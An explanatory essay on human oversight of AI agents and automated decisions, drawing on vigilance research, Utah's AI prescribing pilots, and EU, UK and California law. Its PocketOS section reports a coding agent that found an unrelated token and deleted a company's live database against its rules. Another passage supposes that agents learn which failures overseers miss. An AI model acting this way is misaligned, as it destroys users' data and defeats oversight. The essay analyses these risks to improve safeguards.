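A single cause can affect many machines at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened the traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which caused a backlog and added to the congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. When a car waits for a helper's confirmation, the helper is in the loop for that decision, but supervisors on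 the loop face the same kind of backlog when many machines need them at the same time.

Two months later, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,500 cars had asked for help at once and each of the 70 helpers had answered one request a minute, the last car would have waited about 21 minutes. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether one helper for 43 cars is enough even on a normal day, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their helpers intervene. Cummings, by then a professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

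Waymo responded partly by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also leaves more decisions to the cars. AI agents could have a worse version of the same problem. If a shop runs 50 copies of one agent, a fraudster's trick that fools one copy will probably fool the other 49 at about the same time.

### Watching for something rare

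In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial and looked for the occasional double step. They missed more of these as time went on, and much of the decline came within the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a memo telling the refund clerk to stay alert would probably do little good.

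Psychologists disagree about why detection declines. People may get worse at distinguishing a target from everything else, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. The right remedy for the shop depends on the cause. A clearer screen could help a clerk who can't tell good refunds from bad ones, but not one who fears being blamed for a false alarm.

Monitoring is harder when the events to catch are rare. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%, and people detected a larger proportion of the targets when they were more common. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous commands partly because they saw so few. A safety driver in a self-driving test car, like the one in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, also watches for something that almost never happens.

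Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance research that people cannot effectively monitor a plant for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. She wrote that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

She found a deeper problem in the reason for automating. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. This applies less to the refund agent, since a clerk can open the photograph and decide the case independently. But the shop bought the agent so that clerks would not have to do that.

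Taking over is also harder than doing the job normally. Something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but has had little practice for months. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to a screen by an alarm has no such preparation. Researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, the subject of a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris. People lose track of a situation when a system acts for them, and then have to catch up before they can help.

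Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, uses several of these findings to argue against the label. Four of its seven points concern boredom, speed, network delays and lost skills. The other three are that nobody can oversee all of a system's sensors and data, that few people can review its code while it runs, and that the narrow group who understand such systems may not represent the people affected.

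Leins and Kaspersen contrast today's systems, which decide in milliseconds, with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. By their account, he had 30 minutes to decide. Their points about time and attention are well supported, but their point about code seems too strong. A clerk can stop a payment to a fraudster without reading any code, and Petrov relied on knowing the warning system's limits. Leins and Kaspersen would rather ask whether automation is the right choice for a problem, which is what "human in command" originally referred to in Europe.

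### Agents and the skills of their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, its user gets less practice at looking for and weighing evidence, so those skills fade and the user relies more on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took such shortcuts, assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

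They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, so a tired user who approves a confident, easily skimmed summary may teach the agent to write more like it, which would make the next check harder to do well. An agent might also learn which failures its users rarely catch.

The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and have not measured it. Some of their evidence for skill loss comes from people who wrote essays with chatbots, or from developers' own accounts of getting bored. Testing the same overseers' skills over several years would provide stronger evidence. Still, older research on automation makes the general worry credible, and a company that waits for a long study of agents may find that its experts have already lost their skills.

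Tiredness and lost skill also need different treatment. A break may help a clerk who has watched a dashboard for three hours, but it won't help one who has forgotten how to judge a damage claim. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose breaks and rotation for tired overseers, and regular work without AI to maintain their skills. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At the shop, clerks could decide a few refunds a week without AI.

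### Can better tools restore attention?

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the common reply that alerts, better screens and rotation can solve these problems. But they warn that explanations can be wrong, that users seldom study them closely, and that no screen can make up for a shift that is too long.

The evidence is strongest for breaks. Besides Mackworth's results, the vigilance review describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Both men tested people on simple signals such as moving pointers, so the benefit could be smaller for someone following an agent's long chain of actions. Rotation should help for similar reasons, as long as the next task is different; a clerk who moves from one refund dashboard to another would get little rest.

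The usefulness of an alert depends on the rule that triggers it. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a wind storm, it would keep showing waving trees. They warned that using a bad measure of which machine needs attention could be worse than checking each one in turn.

An alert can also pause the agent before calling a person, which the software company SAS calls a "dynamic" stop. In the cases the software detects, this removes the deadline, because the payment waits until the clerk decides. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Holding a refund is usually both, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

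The evidence on whether better screens help operators is mixed. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators using it fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The drones then waited for attention as long as they did when operators had only a table of text.

Faas and colleagues tested improvements to an interface during their three months with the university tutors. They attended twelve weekly meetings, gave the tutors four questionnaires and held two workshops. After the first workshop they made six changes, which the tutors used for about the last three weeks. The tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own reviews. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to change the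 AI assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

Tutors liked the filter because it let them pick more interesting conversations, and they said that sharing gave them a sense of community. Between the workshops, questionnaire scores for mastery, which covers how well people understand their task and its effects, rose for every tutor but one, whose score stayed the same. Yet all but one rated the work as no better, or worse, at connecting them with other people, and their earlier complaints about the work persisted.

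Tutors also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, a problem that had nothing to do with the screen. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but that someone in charge has to settle them. A refund clerk would have the same problem if the shop never decided whether a scratched kettle counts as damaged.

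The study shows that changes to a screen can make oversight work more bearable, but not that they make it more effective. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, and they had no comparison group. The tutors also read finished conversations and could skip most of the 2,493 interactions, whereas someone who watches an agent live can't choose when the next problem will appear.

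Planted errors could show whether any of these remedies works, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break or retraining. They acknowledge that such testing is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to rate employees. Bainbridge objected that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. The shop could reduce that problem by telling the clerk about each planted error soon afterward. This would also give the clerk the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers.

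## Above the loop: setting limits and reviewing results

When people are above the loop, they oversee the agent by setting limits before it starts and reviewing its results. Nobody approves or watches individual refunds, so the limits have to hold without supervision. The reviews also have to be able to lead to changes.

### What the manager would need

The refund shop's manager, who sets a $200 ceiling and reviews results each month, has only some of the controls that "above the loop" implies. The label also implies a named owner. In *Redesigning Operating Models for Agentic AI at Scale*, the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal recommends that every agent have a human sponsor who answers for it throughout its life. Ownership can be unclear when one agent does several departments' work. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) gives an IBM consultant's example of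 an agent that explains the parental leave policy, calculates an employee's eligibility and starts the leave request. If the agent makes a mistake, the owner could be human resources, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. The owner also needs the authority to tighten the agent's limits or switch it off.

The owner then has to write down what the agent is for. An agent whose only goal is to settle complaints quickly could pay everyone who complains. IMDA warns that such an agent may also conflict with a second agent that blocks large refunds to protect revenue. The written goals should also define a wrong refund, or reviewers will have no standard for judging the results.

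Software has to enforce the limits on money, data and tools. IMDA prefers access controls that make a tool unavailable over prompts that tell the agent not to use it. The shop's $200 ceiling is insufficient because it applies to each payment separately. At 10,000 refunds a day, a malfunctioning agent could pay out $2 million without exceeding the ceiling, while the shop normally pays about $600,000. The agent could also split a $600 refund into three $200 payments. The shop therefore needs a limit on the daily total and a limit per customer. The agent should be able to read the order in question and refund the original card, but not substitute another card or browse other customers' orders.

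Some cases still have to go to a person. Alvarez & Marsal describe an American insurer whose agents pay claims by themselves and refer a claim to a human reviewer when their uncertainty passes a set threshold. This works badly if the agent is confident and wrong. The shop would want some triggers that don't depend on the agent's own assessment, such as a customer's third refund in a month.

The manager also needs a way to halt the agent and undo its work. To halt it reliably, the shop has to cut off its access to the payment system, because the agent may not follow a message telling it to stop. Some of its work may be impossible to undo. The shop can correct a mistaken store credit, but it may never recover cash paid to a fraudster.

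### How much a sample can show

Finally, someone has to review a sample of the refunds. Suppose 1% of them are wrong. Each refund that the reviewer draws at random has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that two are both correct is 0.99 × 0.99. For a sample of *n* refunds:

*chance of finding no error = 0.99ⁿ*

If 1% of refunds are wrong, the chance of finding no errors is about 37% in a sample of 100 and 5% in a sample of 300. A manager who finds nothing wrong in 100 refunds has therefore learned fairly little, while finding nothing wrong in 300 is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

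It follows, as a rule of thumb, that after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, with about 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong, the shop needs to check about 3,000 refunds without finding an error, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. Sampling appeals to large companies mainly because the total number of refunds hardly matters. The manager learns about as much from checking 300 of a month's 300,000 refunds as from checking 300 of one day's 10,000.

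The calculation holds only if the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, like the rushed clerks in the earlier example, the chance that they find none in 300 cases rises from 5% to 41%. The sample also has to include the agent's refusals.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. Suppose three of the month's 300,000 refunds are frauds of $50,000 each. A sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, reviewers would have to read about 63% of all refunds. A ceiling below $50,000 in the payment system would block all three without review.

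Reviews also come too late for irreversible harm. IMDA describes an agent that handles IT requests at Dayos, an automation company. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

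Dayos counts everything in the automated group as fully reversible. That seems too optimistic for access requests. The company can withdraw access the agent should have refused, but by the time of the audit someone may have spent two weeks copying files.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a gradual move from "in the loop" to "above the loop" in medicine. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Patients enter basic health information and upload photos of their faces, and the system recommends a treatment.

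In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says physicians review recommendations for the first 100 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions after the system has issued them. Checks are lighter after that. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, also describes three stages, the last being a review of a weekly sample.

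The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter requirements. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move to weekly after-the-fact reviews only if, across hundreds of cases, physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no "hard stops". In the last stage, reviewers audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

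A hard stop is a rule that makes the software block a patient or refer the case to a person, for instance if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. These limits are much stronger than an instruction to be careful, but the software can apply them only to the information it has, so a patient who doesn't mention a pregnancy may get past the rule.

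A record of no missed hard stops can also be weaker evidence than it sounds, because only some patients should trigger one. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients should, and the system misses an average of one in ten such cases. It has a 35% chance of catching all ten. With 300 patients, 30 of whom should trigger a hard stop, the chance of a perfect record falls to 4%, so the state has good reason to ask for hundreds of cases. The 95% agreement rate could be inflated if physicians see the AI's recommendation first and simply go along with it.

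If the pilot has a critical system failure or a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, pause autonomous prescribing and return to physician review of every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires Nolla to follow the safety protocols in its approved proposal. All parties must sign any amendment, so Nolla can't loosen its limits on its own.

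Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how a sample can mislead. The pilot could originally move to lighter review after filling 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications before that group advances. Under the old rule, a group that made up 2% of renewals could have moved to lighter review after physicians had checked about five of them. If the AI made errors in 1% of cases, physicians would have a 95% chance of seeing no errors in five cases, but only an 8% chance in 250.

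The state's description of Nolla's pilot is evidence of careful design, not of safe results.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in a staging environment (a separate setup for testing). Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them too.

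The agent's written instructions set limits, including a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. But Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realizing that it could also delete data, and Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the hosting company's own systems have to enforce the limits.

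Closer monitoring would probably not have saved the database, because nobody could notice, understand and stop a deletion in the nine seconds the incident took. Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer during those seconds, and then began to get texts because systems were going down.

Crane emphasizes a written "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is good evidence that the agent had the rules, but weak evidence of why it ignored them, because a model's explanation of its own behavior can be wrong. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. His criticisms of both seem fair, but PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and its most recent backup stored elsewhere was three months old.

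The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay suits people above the loop because it gives them time to find a mistake after the agent has made it.

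The two cases differ mainly in what the software would let the AI do:

| Control | Nolla Health, as Utah describes it | PocketOS on April 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The AI can prescribe only approved skin treatments | Written rules prohibited destructive commands, but the token allowed them |
| Referral to a person | Software blocks or refers patients who meet set criteria | The agent could delete live data without anyone's approval |
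| Halt | A serious incident returns every prescription to physician review | The deletion finished before anyone could react |
| Undo | A clinician can change the treatment, but can't erase a bad reaction | Railway recovered the data, after customers had lost access to it |

Dayos reserves 10% of jobs for people, including changes to production systems, so it would not have let its agent access PocketOS's live database.

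### The argument over moving people up

Supporters of the move argue that approving everything is slow and gives false comfort. Chen calls a checkpoint "confirmation theater" if the reviewer approves at least 95% of what the agent produces, and would remove it or replace it with spot checks. That threshold is a poor test by itself, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if the agent is usually right. Chen makes an exception for mistakes that are expensive and irreversible, which is more useful than the threshold.

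He also recommends giving every checkpoint an end date when creating it. Utah's approach seems better because a company that misses a benchmark in a Utah pilot has to stay at the current stage, while an end date removes the reviewer whether or not the agent has become reliable.

Alvarez & Marsal write that agents "should not be constrained by human approvals" if companies want to get full value from them. They report that the insurer's agents settled more than half of claims without a person, some within seconds instead of days. These figures measure speed, and the consultancy gives no figure for how many claims the agents wrongly paid or refused. It does accept that periodic reviews alone are too risky when agents work at machine speed, and recommends adding real-time monitoring.

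Supporters can also point out that managers already govern people this way. The head of a store doesn't approve every sale, but sets rules, looks at the accounts and steps in when something seems wrong. This is a reasonable argument for having people above the loop, provided the organization copies the whole arrangement, including the limits on what a cashier can refund and the lock on the safe. But an employee who found the key to the safe would probably ask before emptying it, and couldn't empty it in nine seconds. Cashiers also rarely all make the same mistake at once, as copies of one agent can.

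Comparing AI to employees may even make managers less careful. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor that found managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. A manager above the loop does little except set limits and review results, so careless reviews would leave the limits as the only effective control.

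Critics worry that a company can put people "above" a system without giving them any operational control over it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised a related concern about Doctronic, whose AI would renew prescriptions independently. In April the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Alvarez & Marsal describe a financial technology company that replaced much of its customer service with AI agents. The agents handled routine questions well, but performance fell on complicated and emotional ones because, in the consultancy's words, "the human role had been removed, not redesigned".

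Tests can show whether a given company has oversight from above or none. Its organization chart would look the same in both cases, with a manager at the top and an agent underneath. IMDA advises companies to attempt forbidden actions before launch and confirm that the restrictions work. The shop could tell a test copy of its agent to pay a $201 refund and see whether the payment system blocks it. It could list every token and password the agent can reach, and what each one permits. It could also run a drill, timing how long the manager takes to cut off the agent and then trying to reverse a batch of test payments.

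The review records should show how many cases the reviewers read, how many errors they found, and what the manager changed as a result. If a year of monthly reviews has led to no changes, the shop can add some wrong refunds to the next sample to see whether the reviewers catch them.

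## What a claim of human involvement changes in law

Records of what reviewers did can also determine which legal duties a company has. Lawmakers and judges, like the Pentagon in its weapons directive, mostly ignore the loop labels and look at what a person could do and did. A claim of human involvement can free a company from some duties and subject it to others. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, describes both effects in data protection law. Human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and the law can also require it.

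### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person "similarly significantly", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing a $60 refund may not be serious enough, although a customer could argue that it denies a legal right to the money.

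Suppose the refund shop also sells kitchens on credit, and software decides who gets credit. If no employee takes part, the shop may do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorizes it, or the customer explicitly consents. The shop must also tell applicants that it uses automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If it relies on a contract or consent, applicants can also give their side, contest the result and have a person look at their case.

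These special duties do not apply if an employee plays a real part in each decision, which gives the shop a reason to add a person, or at least to say that it has one. Reviewing 1,000 applications a day for ten minutes each would take about 21 employees. If the shop admitted that the decisions were automated and 30 applicants a day asked for a review, one or two employees could spend 20 minutes on each request. The cheapest option would be to have someone click "confirm" on every application, which at five seconds a click would take less than an hour and a half a day. If that counted as human involvement, the shop would avoid the special duties at almost no expense.

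Wilson and colleagues criticize this incentive. They see a similar one in the proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn by the EU, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. But they overstate the point by suggesting that a decision with human involvement has no GDPR protection. The shop would still need a lawful basis for using an applicant's data, and would have to keep the data accurate and let the applicant see it. The applicant would lose the extra protection of Article 22, including the right to have a person reconsider the decision.

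### A score can already be a decision

In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made this escape harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its clients made the decisions.

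After the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The EU Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The third condition was that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. On this point, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in "almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the company that produces the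 score is already making an automated decision.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, it would have to explain a score it didn't know how to calculate, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to. They also described Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company breaks it even if nobody objects. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

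The ruling limits what a company gains by putting a person at the end of a process. A bank employee who confirms each refusal is in the loop for the loan. But the judges treated the score as a decision of its own, and the employee has no part in calculating it. If the kitchen shop buys scores and almost always refuses applicants below a cutoff, the firm that sells the scores could have duties under Article 22, whatever the shop's employees do afterwards.

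As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. A score that lenders often disregard might not count as a decision, and the judges did not say how often lenders would have to disregard it. A lender's override rate for low scores is therefore legal evidence. A low override rate matters even if the scores are accurate, because the court considered how far the score determined the result.

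### Uber's human in the loop

A company had relied on the phrase "human in the loop" in a Dutch court eight months earlier, but it did not help. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to learn how the companies' software made decisions about them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that they asked Ola about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how it allocated rides. The disputed Uber decisions included deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

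Uber argued that people had reviewed its decisions. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the judges rejected this "human in the loop" defense because, on the facts, the reviews were only symbolic. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change a decision and has to consider all the relevant data. An approval gate that holds every deactivation until someone clicks would not be enough.

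The drivers mostly won the information they wanted. In the case BDK Advokati discusses, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, while the fourth had not shown enough. The Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) likewise writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the requests in all three cases. Accounts differ on trade secrets. Eurofound reports that companies cannot use them to withhold information that helps explain a decision. BDK Advokati says more narrowly that Uber never argued that refusing all information was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets. On that reading, a company that withheld less and explained why might do better.

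Uber also faced financial penalties for failing to comply with the ruling. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, a drivers' union that took part in the case, reports that in October 2023 a lower court found Uber had still not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. The union says the penalty grew by €4,000 for each further day of delay.

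In a newer Dutch case, the nonprofit foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses who is offered it (*Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim). Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are one side's claims and a preliminary estimate. If the court accepts that pay and ride offers affect drivers significantly, Uber would need one of the legal exceptions, because it makes these decisions too often for an employee to review each one.

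### What counts as involvement in Britain

Since February 5, 2026, Britain's version of the GDPR, as amended by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, has defined a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but it lets a government minister specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful.

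In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningfully involved.

The ICO illustrates this with a recruiting tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is told to review everyone and can see every score and answer, but in practice reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. The employer can therefore truthfully tell green candidates, but not red ones, that a person made the decision.

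The evidence the ICO saw indicated that many decisions were solely automated, often because managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. Most employers it spoke to had believed their tools only supported human decisions. An approval rate for the whole process could hide this. If managers read 50 green applications carefully and reject 150 red ones at a glance, they may overrule the software several times and still have no meaningful part in three-quarters of the decisions.

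People on or above the loop may not count as involved under the ICO's test. A clerk who has ten minutes to veto each credit refusal can influence it in time, but is involved only in the cases the clerk actually considers. Refusals that go out while the clerk is at lunch are solely automated. Someone above the loop would normally fail the test, because a monthly review comes after the decision has taken effect. Setting the limits beforehand doesn't count either. The ICO excludes work on a model's design or configuration because it happens long before the software assesses any particular person. A company that moves its people above the loop, as McKinsey recommends, should therefore expect its significant decisions to fall under the rules for automated ones.

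The Act makes it easier for a company to admit that a decision is automated. Under the old Article 22, a company could automate a significant decision only if one of three exceptions applied. It can now generally do so if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO tells employers they can either involve a person properly in every decision or automate openly with these safeguards.

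This should weaken the incentive to pretend that a human reviews decisions, since the honest alternative is now easier. But under the second option, a person looks at a case only when someone asks, so a wrongly rejected applicant who doesn't complain will never get a human review.

British law also contains a much weaker test. For the intelligence services, the rules on "entirely automated" processing do not cover a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. An officer who has a working "reject" button and never considers using it would apparently satisfy this wording, but would fail the test that applies to employers. Parliament adopted both tests in the same section of the same Act, so whether a claim of human involvement is true can depend on which organization makes it.

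Whether human involvement counts as meaningful depends partly on records. In 2019, the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed them", according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A company can offer notes, viewing times or the results of tests with planted errors as evidence. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on March 31, 2026, and took comments until May 29. It plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice.

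### California's definition

California defines human involvement in regulations under its consumer privacy law. The regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyze it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

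A clerk who has never learned what a score of 640 means fails the first part of California's definition. One who approves everything without reading fails the second, and one who reads every file but must follow the software's recommendation fails the third. The definition is more precise than the British Act, but it sets no minimum review time. A company could argue that a reviewer who spent 72 seconds on a credit application had "analyzed" it, and a regulator would have to show that nobody could do so that quickly.

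A business that meets the definition falls outside the rules for this technology, under what the National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception. Otherwise, according to Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, employers must carry out detailed risk assessments, notify people before using the technology, and honor certain rights to opt out and to get information. Businesses have the same incentive to claim human involvement as in Europe, but in California they at least know what they have to prove.

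The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses have longer to comply with the parts on automated decisions. According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, those already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to issue the required notices.

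### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Adding a person to a process can take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements for such systems, including risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider must meet these too, so it cannot make up for an inaccurate system by adding a reviewer.

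The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an AI system that the shop used to rank applicants for clerk jobs would be. Its supplier would have to deliver it so that the shop's overseers can do the five things listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers should understand what the system can and can't do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The shop's recruiter might need to know that the system ranks people with career breaks unreliably, and be able to notice if it suddenly puts every applicant from one town at the bottom.

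Overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is the hardest clause to test, because a supplier could display a warning above every ranking, and the recruiter could remember it and still accept whatever the system recommends.

To *interpret the output*, the recruiter has to be able to tell whether a score of 82 means the applicant has an 82% chance of doing well in the job or ranks higher than 82% of the other applicants.

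Overseers should be able, "in any particular situation", to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter needs a way to interview someone the system ranked last. Software that shows only the top ten applicants would make this difficult.

Overseers should be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The full text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the system to halt "in a safe state". For a hiring system, that might mean holding the remaining applications for a person instead of rejecting them all.

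Article 14 goes further for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, this is the only place where the Act requires a specific number of people. Separate checks matter because a second person who only countersigns the first one's answer adds very little.

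None of the five clauses uses "in the loop", "on the loop" or "above the loop"; commentators added those labels. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 publications on the Act and divides human involvement into "human-on-the-loop", for monitoring and supervision, and "human-in-the-loop", for active participation in decisions. This division is a reasonable way to organize the literature, but a supplier can't comply by choosing a label. For example, an approval gate would satisfy the override clause but wouldn't help a recruiter interpret the number 82.

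The five clauses also don't require a person to approve each decision. A recruiter on the loop could satisfy them with good training, a clear display and a stop button. Someone above the loop might too, if they could still examine and reverse individual results. But reversing a rejection helps little once the shop has filled the job.

A company can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, while the test under Article 22 of the GDPR is whether someone took a real part in the particular decision. If a recruiter could have overruled the system's rejection of an applicant but never looked at the application, the company may have the oversight the AI Act requires and still owe the applicant the GDPR's extra protections.

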